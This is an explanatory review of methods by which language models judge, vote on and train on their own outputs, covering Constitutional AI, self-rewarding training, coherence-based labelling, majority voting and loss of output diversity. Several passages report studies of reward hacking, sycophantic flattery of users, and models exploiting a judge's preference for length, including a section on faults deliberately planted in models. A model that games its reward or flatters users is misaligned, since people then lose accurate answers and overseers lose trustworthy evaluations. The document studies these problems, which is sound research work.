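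*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) states the standard more fully. The researchers began with a 52-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm. When a user asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had it correct such responses.

1. Show the model its response and ask it to criticise the response according to a written principle, for instance by identifying anything harmful or illegal.
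2. Ask it to rewrite the response to remove the problem. In the wifi example, it now advised against the break-in as an invasion of privacy.
3. Repeat with another principle, chosen at random from 16, for a total of four revisions.
4. Train a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses.

They did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Next, the trained model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. They trained a separate preference model on these choices and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

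The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, so the model could produce much better responses than it normally did. This supports the optimistic view, but it does not show that the model diagnosed its faults correctly. Bai and colleagues found that its criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and that large models did nearly as well when they rewrote the response without criticizing it first. Much of the improvement may therefore come from following an instruction to be harmless, which the original prompt lacked.

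Crowdworkers who compared responses judged the final models less harmful than models trained on people's judgements of harm. Part of this advantage reflects a change in the standard. The crowdworkers in these tests were told to prefer a response that explained its objections over an equally harmless evasion. The rival models were trained on earlier judgements, from workers who simply chose the more harmless response and so often rewarded evasion.

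Too much training against the preference model exaggerated its preferences, as the pessimistic view predicts. Some models became overly harsh or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did making the judge's preferences less extreme. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it assigned nearly all the probability to one response in almost every comparison, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

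The procedure did without human labels for harm, but people still guided it by writing the principles and supplying 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The judge in the second stage was usually a pretrained model with no assistant training, so it may not have shared all the tendencies of the model it was judging.

### Grading responses for the next round of training

Self-rewarding training uses the same model as writer and judge throughout, so its judgement can change along with its responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 grading examples chosen because their grades agreed with people's rankings. Each round then had four steps.

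1. Generate new prompts, using a separate fixed model.
2. Draw four responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the current model grade each response out of five, three times, and average the grades. The grading prompt awards points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity.
4. Pair the highest-graded response with the lowest, and train the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

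The table shows the model's results after its initial training and after each of two rounds of training on its own grades. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, and "agreement with people" is the share of response pairs that the model ranked the same way people did.

| Measure | Initial training | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
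| Response length, relative to start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, and the model became a slightly better judge even though no person graded anything new. But most of its skill as a judge came from people. The initial grading examples had raised its agreement with human judges from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-training added only three points.

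The increase in length makes the win rate hard to interpret. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so the model may have learned to write for a bias it shares with GPT-4, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The later models also did better in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, but human readers can prefer length too. Accuracy on school mathematics fell slightly, which suggests that the model learned to present its knowledge more attractively rather than to reason better.

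The experiment provides almost no evidence about honesty or harmlessness, because Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety. They suggest that a model might catch harder safety problems as its judgement improves. This would require its judgement of safety to improve along with its judgement of helpfulness, and they did not test whether it does. Two rounds are also too few to rule out the late collapse seen with other self-rewards.

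Later methods changed how the model judges its own responses. Meta-Rewarding, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, has the model grade its own judgements as well and trains it on the better ones. This is meant to keep the model's judging from falling behind its writing, since it would then learn to write responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The method also corrects for length. But the same model writes the responses, judges them and grades the judgements, so a preference that affects all three roles could persist. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response, because the original method did poorly in mathematics.

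A theoretical account, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), replaces the written grade with the log-probability of the response under the current model, which makes its training objective ordinary sharpening. This could help the flattering model only if frank responses had higher probabilities than flattering ones. The theory does not explain why a written grading prompt would identify better conduct.

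### Labels that predict one another

The previous methods judge each response or pair of responses separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead have a model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. Each label might state whether a claim is true or which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

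$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The first part measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can infer each label $y_i$ from all the others. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without this penalty, the search might give every example the same label, which would be easy to predict. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two parts.

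Finding the best set of labels is impractical, so the algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a good one.

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
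4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep it with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and shrinks as the search goes on.

The researchers then trained the same pretrained model on the labels it had produced. The table compares the results with those from training on reference labels. The reference labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and judgements by single crowdworkers for the third. Accuracy on the third task means agreement with the majority of four people.

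| Task | Own labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is the claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K: is the solution right? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

These results are strong evidence that a pretrained model contains usable concepts of truth and helpfulness, but they also raise a concern. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as the model's own but had random errors, and it worked less well. They suspect that the model's labels fit its understanding better. If so, the model's mistakes are consistent with its other beliefs, which could make them harder to notice and easier to learn.

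Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and these labels trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they show that the assistant met an existing standard without testing whether that standard was right.

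ICM can find a concept only if the model already associates it with the question. To test this, Wen and colleagues arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore expect people to keep writing the principles and checking how the model interprets them.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the examples contain a more noticeable pattern than the one the user wants. When statements differed in both factual accuracy and political leaning, most unsupervised methods separated them by political leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. In another test, the model had to identify which of two mathematical solutions was correct. Adding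 a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, lowered accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues used small or old models that answered without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. Instead of ICM, they tested a method that takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. Still, the results show how a method can find a coherent set of labels that answers the wrong question. Combining several unsupervised methods, or adding easy examples with known answers, only partly helped.

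### Why agreement is not evidence of good aims

An example from Wen and colleagues shows exactly where the values enter. The model has to label four claims true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. Labelling only claims 2 and 4 true satisfies these rules, but so does the reverse, labelling only claims 1 and 3 true. The first labelling scores higher only because of the pretrained model's concept of harmlessness. A model with the opposite concept would give the reversed labels the higher score, and those labels would predict one another just as well.

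In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in general terms. They prove a lower bound on the accuracy of methods that favour coherent behaviour across many prompts, but the bound depends on how closely the pretrained model matches the source of the correct answers. In their account, the supervision is already in the pretrained model, and searching for coherence only applies it. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of revising principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Some philosophers have worried that such mutual support is circular.

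Agreement among samples has the same weakness. Suppose one model is frank in 95% of its samples and another flatters in 95%. In 20 samples, each will give its usual kind of response about 19 times, so someone who sees only the vote shares can't tell the models apart. Reading the responses would reveal the difference, but then the evidence comes from the reader's judgement of their content.

Agreement among a model's samples is better evidence of correct arithmetic than of good aims, because arithmetic mistakes tend to differ from sample to sample. Even in arithmetic, researchers needed an answer key to establish that agreement and accuracy go together. A wrong aim produces similar errors across samples. For example, a model disposed to please the user will tend to flatter in every sample, and the more consistently it does so, the more its samples agree.

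### Training away faults that researchers planted

To test this directly, Africa and Mani gave models known faults and then trained them to be more consistent. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to make 108 faulty versions. The four faults were:

- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour that develops after training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice;
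- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematical problem;
- reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

They then applied seven training methods that need no correct answers. One selected the most confident of three responses, and another had the model revise its own draft. With the revision method, reward hacking declined in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about three quarters. Sycophancy, however, declined in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, so every method made it worse more often than better. Reliance on misleading patterns changed little.

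Africa and Mani expect consistency training to weaken faults that appear only in some circumstances and to strengthen coherent, stable ones. The results fit this expectation, but the improvements are not good evidence that the models recognised their faults, because much of the decline in faults also occurred when the researchers trained models on their own responses without any selection. The planted faults may have been shallow, so that the models often behaved normally on new prompts and then learned from that behaviour. However, selection and revision did contribute to the increase in sycophancy, which supports the pessimistic view.

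These figures show how often each fault increased or decreased, not by how much. The "self-rewarding" method was also much weaker than Yuan and colleagues' method. It graded a single response and added the grade to the training text, so it never chose between a better response and a worse one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a capable judge asked specifically about flattery could achieve.

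Consistency can also mean responding the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to do this. In the business example, the model might point out the flaw when it doesn't know who wrote the plan. That response then becomes the training target for prompts in which the user claims the plan as their own. The method depends on a person deciding that authorship should not affect the assessment, and on the model being frank when the cue is absent. Africa and Mani included two versions of this method, and both increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. The conflict with the 2025 paper's result may come from the starting models, which Africa and Mani had deliberately trained to confirm users' answers.

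## What is lost when the most common answer always wins

A model's most common answer to an arithmetic problem is its best guess at a fact, but many questions have no factual answer. Suppose people ask a model whether their city should ban cars from its centre, and it argues for a ban in 55% of samples and against one in 45%. The most common answer is "yes", but that view need not be better argued or more widely held than the opposing one.

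With enough samples, a majority vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, even if that answer has only a narrow lead. The table shows how often the vote returns the leading view for this split and for an even closer one.

| Samples in the vote | Split of 55 to 45 | Split of 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% |
| 5 | 59% | 52% |
| 51 | 76% | 56% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% |
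| 10,001 | practically 100% | 98% |

If a million people asked about the car ban and each got a single response, about 450,000 would get the case against it. If each instead got the majority answer from 1,001 samples, fewer than 1,000 would, and nobody would learn that the model's answers were split. A low temperature has a similar effect without a vote. If the model answers with a single token, "yes" or "no", a temperature of 0.1 raises the share of "yes" from 55% to 88%.

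The winner can also depend on how a program groups the answers. Suppose 40% of samples favour the ban, 35% oppose it because of the cost to shops, and 25% oppose it as unfair to disabled drivers. The ban wins if the program counts these as three answers, but loses by 60 to 40 if it counts only yes or no. In arithmetic, "18" and "$18" are plainly the same answer, but here someone has to decide whether to count the two objections as the same answer.

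*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that the usual argument for voting requires each voter to be right more often than chance. That condition is meaningless when a question has no right answer, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the majority answer on the car ban to a single response.

### Where the most common answer comes from

Models favor some answers partly because those answers appear more often in the training text. When asked to name a US state, models often answer California or Texas, and a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would also name much-discussed states more often. Later training can exaggerate these differences.

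Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this exaggeration to the people whose preferences guide the training. (They are not the Zhang, Cheng and Chu who studied entropy rewards.) Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share this taste, the reward that a model learns from their choices contains a bonus for typical text:

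$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, its log-probability under the base model stands for how typical it is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training that maximises this reward, with a penalty of $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, leads to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

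The last factor is constant among equally good responses, which leaves a power distribution. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 6, and the probabilities of two equally good responses change from 55% and 45% to 77% and 23%. A majority vote over 51 samples has about the same effect, but here the change is in the model's weights.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

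This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Raters may prefer the more probable of two equally correct responses because it is clearer. The estimates also use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses that of the whole response, so they cannot be used to determine how large $\gamma$ is for any real model.

### How much variety training removes

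Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurements in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 responses and measured how much these differed in wording, meaning and logical content. Reinforcement learning substantially reduced the variety of responses to a single prompt. It also made responses to different prompts more alike, though less so.

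Newer work suggests that preference training is often not the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output diversity in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

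| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training (DPO) | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety at the first stage, when it learned to imitate reasoning from just two other models. Instruct began from that narrowed model, regained some variety from a broader set of examples, and lost much of it again in preference training. Zhang and colleagues' own measurements on poems show a similar pattern, with variety falling from 45.4% in the Llama base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop came before training used any annotator's preferences, so typicality bias can explain only part of the loss.

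Training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, with some datasets, some models produce more varied output than the data they should match.

The most relevant result for contested questions is that Think lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning on PRISM, a set of conversations about values. But this measure, the distance between sentence vectors, can also fall because responses share a style. In a separate test for contradictions, Think's responses to the same prompt still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several points of view or mere incoherence.

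### Different models, similar answers

If one model has settled on a single view, consulting several models may not restore the others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled each model 50 times. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, by the same kind of vector measure. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

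These figures are hard to judge without knowing how similar two responses with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues give only the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, and acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) builds a stricter baseline from the original responses. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

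Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the responses from 43 of the original models. The rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. A majority vote would return the river every time and discard the others. We don't yet know whether the models are less varied than people, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and neither research group measured how often they do so today.

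Evidence about errors is firmer, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

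Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time, so a pair that agreed 91% of the time would score 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities. Across 130 open-weight models from before 2025, the score rose with accuracy. The cause is uncertain, though harder questions did not explain much of the rise.

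Voting across models helps less when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers must be lucky guesses. Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse, because it also included weaker models. A mixed panel can still be better than repeated samples from one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining models improves accuracy to the extent that their errors differ. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) resampled single models on yes-or-no judgements, and the verdicts were so alike that a vote of three was barely more accurate than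 a single verdict.

Another problem with a panel of models is that, on contested questions, its result can depend on which models the user includes and how the program counts their answers. If 25 models each favour the car ban in 55% of samples, taking one sample from each has the same effect as taking 25 from a single model. But if the models lean in different directions, two ways of counting can give opposite results, and neither measures public opinion. Suppose three models favour the ban in 55% of samples and two in only 20%. Giving each model one vote for its most common answer approves the ban by three to two, while pooling equal numbers of samples from each model rejects it, because only 41% of all the samples favour it.

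### The case for concentration

Much of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers, though the share differs by task. Every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved at least 94% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems within 16 attempts, but the base model was right on only 56% of single attempts, compared with 93% for Think. On a set of short programming tasks, incorrect programs accounted for about 62% of the lost variety. When models had to follow precise formatting instructions, however, 83% of the loss was among correct responses.

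Concentration can raise quality even in creative writing. Think and Instruct's stories were 63% less varied than the base model's, but a judging model preferred them more than 97% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also found that models with less varied output did better on kinds of prompts that were absent from their training.

Concentration also suppresses rare bad responses. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to some medical question in 1% of samples and its other replies all agree. A majority vote over five samples returns the dangerous reply about once in 100,000 times, so among a million people who ask, the expected number who receive it falls from 10,000 to about ten. Predictability is also valuable in itself. With single responses to the car-ban question, two users get the same view only about half the time. Such inconsistency would be unacceptable if the question were whether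 they qualified for a benefit. It also makes a model harder to test, because a tester can infer little about the next response from the last one.

These arguments are strongest where the discarded responses are mistakes or where people in the same position need the same decision. They do not justify giving everyone the same side of a political dispute. On political questions, a developer can make the model decline to take sides or use one of several methods to preserve the minority answer.

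### Asking for several answers

Verbalized Sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes only the prompt. The prompt asks the model for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, with a probability for each. Asking for responses with probabilities below 10% makes the answers more unusual. The idea is that a model asked for a distribution of jokes will give a typical spread of them, instead of the single most typical joke it gives when asked for one.

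On creative tasks, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much measured variety as an ordinary request. In the poem experiment, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after preference training, while an ordinary request kept less than a quarter. People who rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed the difference.

| Task | One response per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
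|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a list could do better than Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers, it found 92.8% of the valid ones if asked for all the answers, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. So asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers at once.

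Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference alone cannot restore the lost variety. But the only change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, and the results with lists show that at least some alternatives survive training. More varied text does not guarantee more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety across models. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

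Several answers take longer to read than one, and smaller models write somewhat worse when they produce five at once. A list can also give a fringe view the same prominence as a common one. A system that has to act, for instance by approving or refusing a request, still needs a rule for choosing one answer.

### Matching a target or reporting the split

A developer can instead train a model so that its answers follow a chosen distribution. If 60% of a city's residents favour the car ban, the model would argue for it in 60% of responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to such a target whether its answers start out too similar or too varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists related training methods, including one that trains on many valid responses to the same prompt and another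 that keeps good but rare responses.

Drawing answers at random from a target distribution suits simulations of a population. When models played people being asked to donate to charity, Verbalized Sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants, without further training. Random drawing suits advice less well, because each user still sees only one view. Someone also has to choose the target distribution. One based on training text would over-represent people who write a lot, while one based on a survey of residents would reproduce popular errors along with legitimate disagreement.

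Reporting the split avoids leaving the answer to chance. After a vote, the program already has the counts, so it can show that 55% of samples favoured the ban and give the best argument from each side. The main drawback is that the split can be imprecise. With 51 samples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to establish which view leads, but with 1,001 it is about three.

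Even a precise report of how a model's samples split describes only the model. If training has turned an even division among people into 95 to 5 among samples, the report will make a contested question look settled. Asking the model to estimate how people divide may not correct this. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements of each response or pair of responses and found that language models' scores matched human ratings less well where the annotators disagreed, which is where an accurate estimate matters most.

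## Testing a self-score before relying on it

A self-reward that works for one model can fail for another. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compared the most confident response from each of seven models with a response picked at random from the same model. Averaged over six benchmarks, the confident response had better reasoning in four models and worse reasoning in three. Anyone who plans to select responses by a self-reward should therefore test it on their own model and kind of prompt. A few hundred prompts with known answers are enough for most of the test, but not for detecting very small gains.

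### Four accuracies from one set of samples

Draw one greedy response and, say, 64 random responses to each prompt, and save their text, token counts and scores. These give four figures:

1. single-response accuracy, the average share of random responses that are right;
2. greedy accuracy;
3. coverage, the share of prompts with at least one right response;
4. the modal-hit rate, estimated by the accuracy of a vote over all 64.

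Suppose the results are 52%, 55%, 86% and 63%. The baseline is greedy decoding's 55%, because it needs only one response. Voting raises accuracy by about eight points, to 63%. Coverage is 86%, so a better selection rule could add up to 23 more points on prompts where a right answer appeared but lost the vote. If coverage were only 57%, no selection rule could beat greedy decoding by more than two points, and the test could end there.

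A majority vote does not identify the model's most likely answer on every prompt. As a rough check, the leading answer is uncertain if its lead is less than twice the square root of the top two answers' combined votes. With 26 votes against 19, the lead is 7 and the threshold is about 13, so more samples could reverse the result.

### Right above wrong on the same prompt

The next step is to pair each right response with each wrong response to the same prompt and count how often the right one scores higher, with ties counting as half. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed this measure, within-question discrimination. An invented example with one easy prompt and one hard one shows why the pairs must come from the same prompt.

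| | Right responses | Wrong responses | Score A (right / wrong) | Score B (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| Hard prompt | 1 | 9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| Right above wrong, all pairs | – | – | 90% | 19% |
| Right above wrong, same prompt | – | – | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the top-scoring response | – | – | 50% | 100% |

Score A only separates easy prompts from hard ones, so using it to choose among responses to the same prompt is no better than choosing at random. Choosing by Score B always gives the right response, but a test that pooled all the pairs across prompts would reject it.

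This measure weights prompts unequally. A prompt with 32 right and 32 wrong responses contributes 1,024 pairs, while one with 63 right and 1 wrong contributes 63. Computing the measure for each prompt and then averaging corrects this. Reporting how many prompts contributed also helps, since prompts with only right or only wrong responses contribute no pairs.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same problem on 5,000 prompts from a public chat service. GPT-5 graded four responses to each prompt, all written by Llama models. Across all responses, its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but within prompts the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg expresses the practical value of a score as recovery:

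$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of selected} - \text{quality of random}}{\text{quality of best} - \text{quality of random}}$$

GPT-5's grades recovered 21% of the possible improvement, partly because two thirds of the pairs had tied grades. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt's candidates raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the serious candidates. A fair test should therefore use only responses the system would actually choose among. GPT-5 was an outside judge here, but the same test works for a model's grades of its own responses.

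Sharpening by log-probability requires a further check, because it depends on the size of the differences as well as the ranking. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a gap $\delta(\alpha)$ between the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses drawn from the power distribution. If $\delta$ is the difference between their averages and $P$ is the accuracy on a prompt, differentiating the power distribution gives

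$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

More sharpening therefore helps exactly as long as the gap is positive. In the invented arithmetic problem, the gap is +0.53 at power 1 and −0.60 at power 2, and accuracy peaks at a power between 1 and 2. A positive gap in ordinary samples justifies only a small increase in the power. The gap then needs to be measured again on the sharpened samples.

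### Reading the curve of accuracy against N

The saved responses can also be reused to measure how accuracy changes with the number of samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 30 responses per question, took 500 random sets of each size from them, applied the selection rule to every set and averaged the results. Sets nearly as large as the pool share most of their responses, so the accuracy estimates at those sizes look more certain than they are.

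When majority-vote accuracy levels off as samples are added, the vote has usually settled on the model's most likely answers, and further samples only use more compute. If coverage is still rising, the model is producing correct answers that the vote cannot select. If accuracy rises and then falls, the model's most likely answer is wrong on many of the prompts where the vote is close, so sampling should stop near the peak.

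For best-of-N, a decline in accuracy as $N$ grows means the highest-scoring responses tend to be wrong. A plateau does not rule out a decline at larger $N$, because a rare response with an even higher score may still turn up.

A decline may not be due to the selection rule, so it helps to check whether single-response accuracy is the same at every $N$. It differed across $N$ in Nitarach's competition runs, which had a fixed total running time.

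### Counting the tokens spent on grading

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tokens. Suppose a response takes 1,000 tokens and a written grade takes 500. Generating and grading ten responses then takes 15,000 tokens, so the fair comparison is with a vote of 15 ungraded responses. If the grades add two points to a vote of ten but five more votes would also add two points, grading is no better than generating more responses.

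The number of tokens needed to grade a response varies greatly. For P(True), Taubenfeld and colleagues added a grading prompt of about 20 tokens to the end of each response and generated a single token. The model had already processed the response, so it did not have to do so again. Zhao and colleagues' careful checks took about 13,000 tokens each. For universal self-consistency, the count should include input tokens.

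A method's advantage can disappear when all the tokens it uses are counted. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly instead of grading each one, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than grading each response separately once all tokens were counted, both for GPT-5 in a pilot and for a smaller judge.

### Gains that do not come from the score

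Even at equal cost, a gain may have nothing to do with the score's ability to recognise right answers.

**Unreadable responses.** Suppose a fifth of the responses contain no readable answer and half of the rest are right. Single-response accuracy is 40%, but a rule that skips unreadable responses and picks at random among the others reaches 50%. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) counts incomplete and truncated responses as wrong, which is sound if it applies to every method. The baselines should then include a random choice among readable responses.

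Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of which used a model's confidence as the reward. Most of the papers reported much lower accuracy for the untrained model than its developers or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. Better answer extraction, the recommended temperature, a longer output limit or a few worked examples in the prompt could have produced much of the apparent gain.

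Landesberg adjusted five judges' grades using response length. The overall correlation with the reference scores rose by 38% on average, but recovery rose by only 2.6 points. Length helped selection a little by breaking ties, but among pairs with different grades, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points. A simple control is to check whether selecting by self-reward beats both always selecting the shortest response and always selecting the longest. In Mallappa's tests on MATH-500, DeepConf did not beat selecting the shortest.

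**Answer format.** In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) audited a selection method for models that answer questions about images. The method collects eight responses that include reasoning. It then crops, masks or slightly alters the image, collects 24 short answers without reasoning, and favours answers that stay the same when the image changes. As a control, Zheng and Kurban collected 24 short answers to the unaltered image and took a plain vote over all 32 responses. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with self-certainty applied to a pool of 32 responses in the last two columns.

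| Benchmark | Vote of 8 long | Altered images | Control | Self-certainty alone | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 47.1% | 88.1% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 17.9% | 25.1% |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 44.7% | 50.1% |
| ViLP (misleading prompts) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 54.0% |

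On TextVQA, the method gained almost 32 points, and the control gained slightly more without altering any image. The improvement came from asking for short answers, which a control that matched only the number of responses, and not their format, would not have revealed. Self-certainty alone did worse than the control on every benchmark, and a vote weighted by self-certainty rank did about as well as the control.

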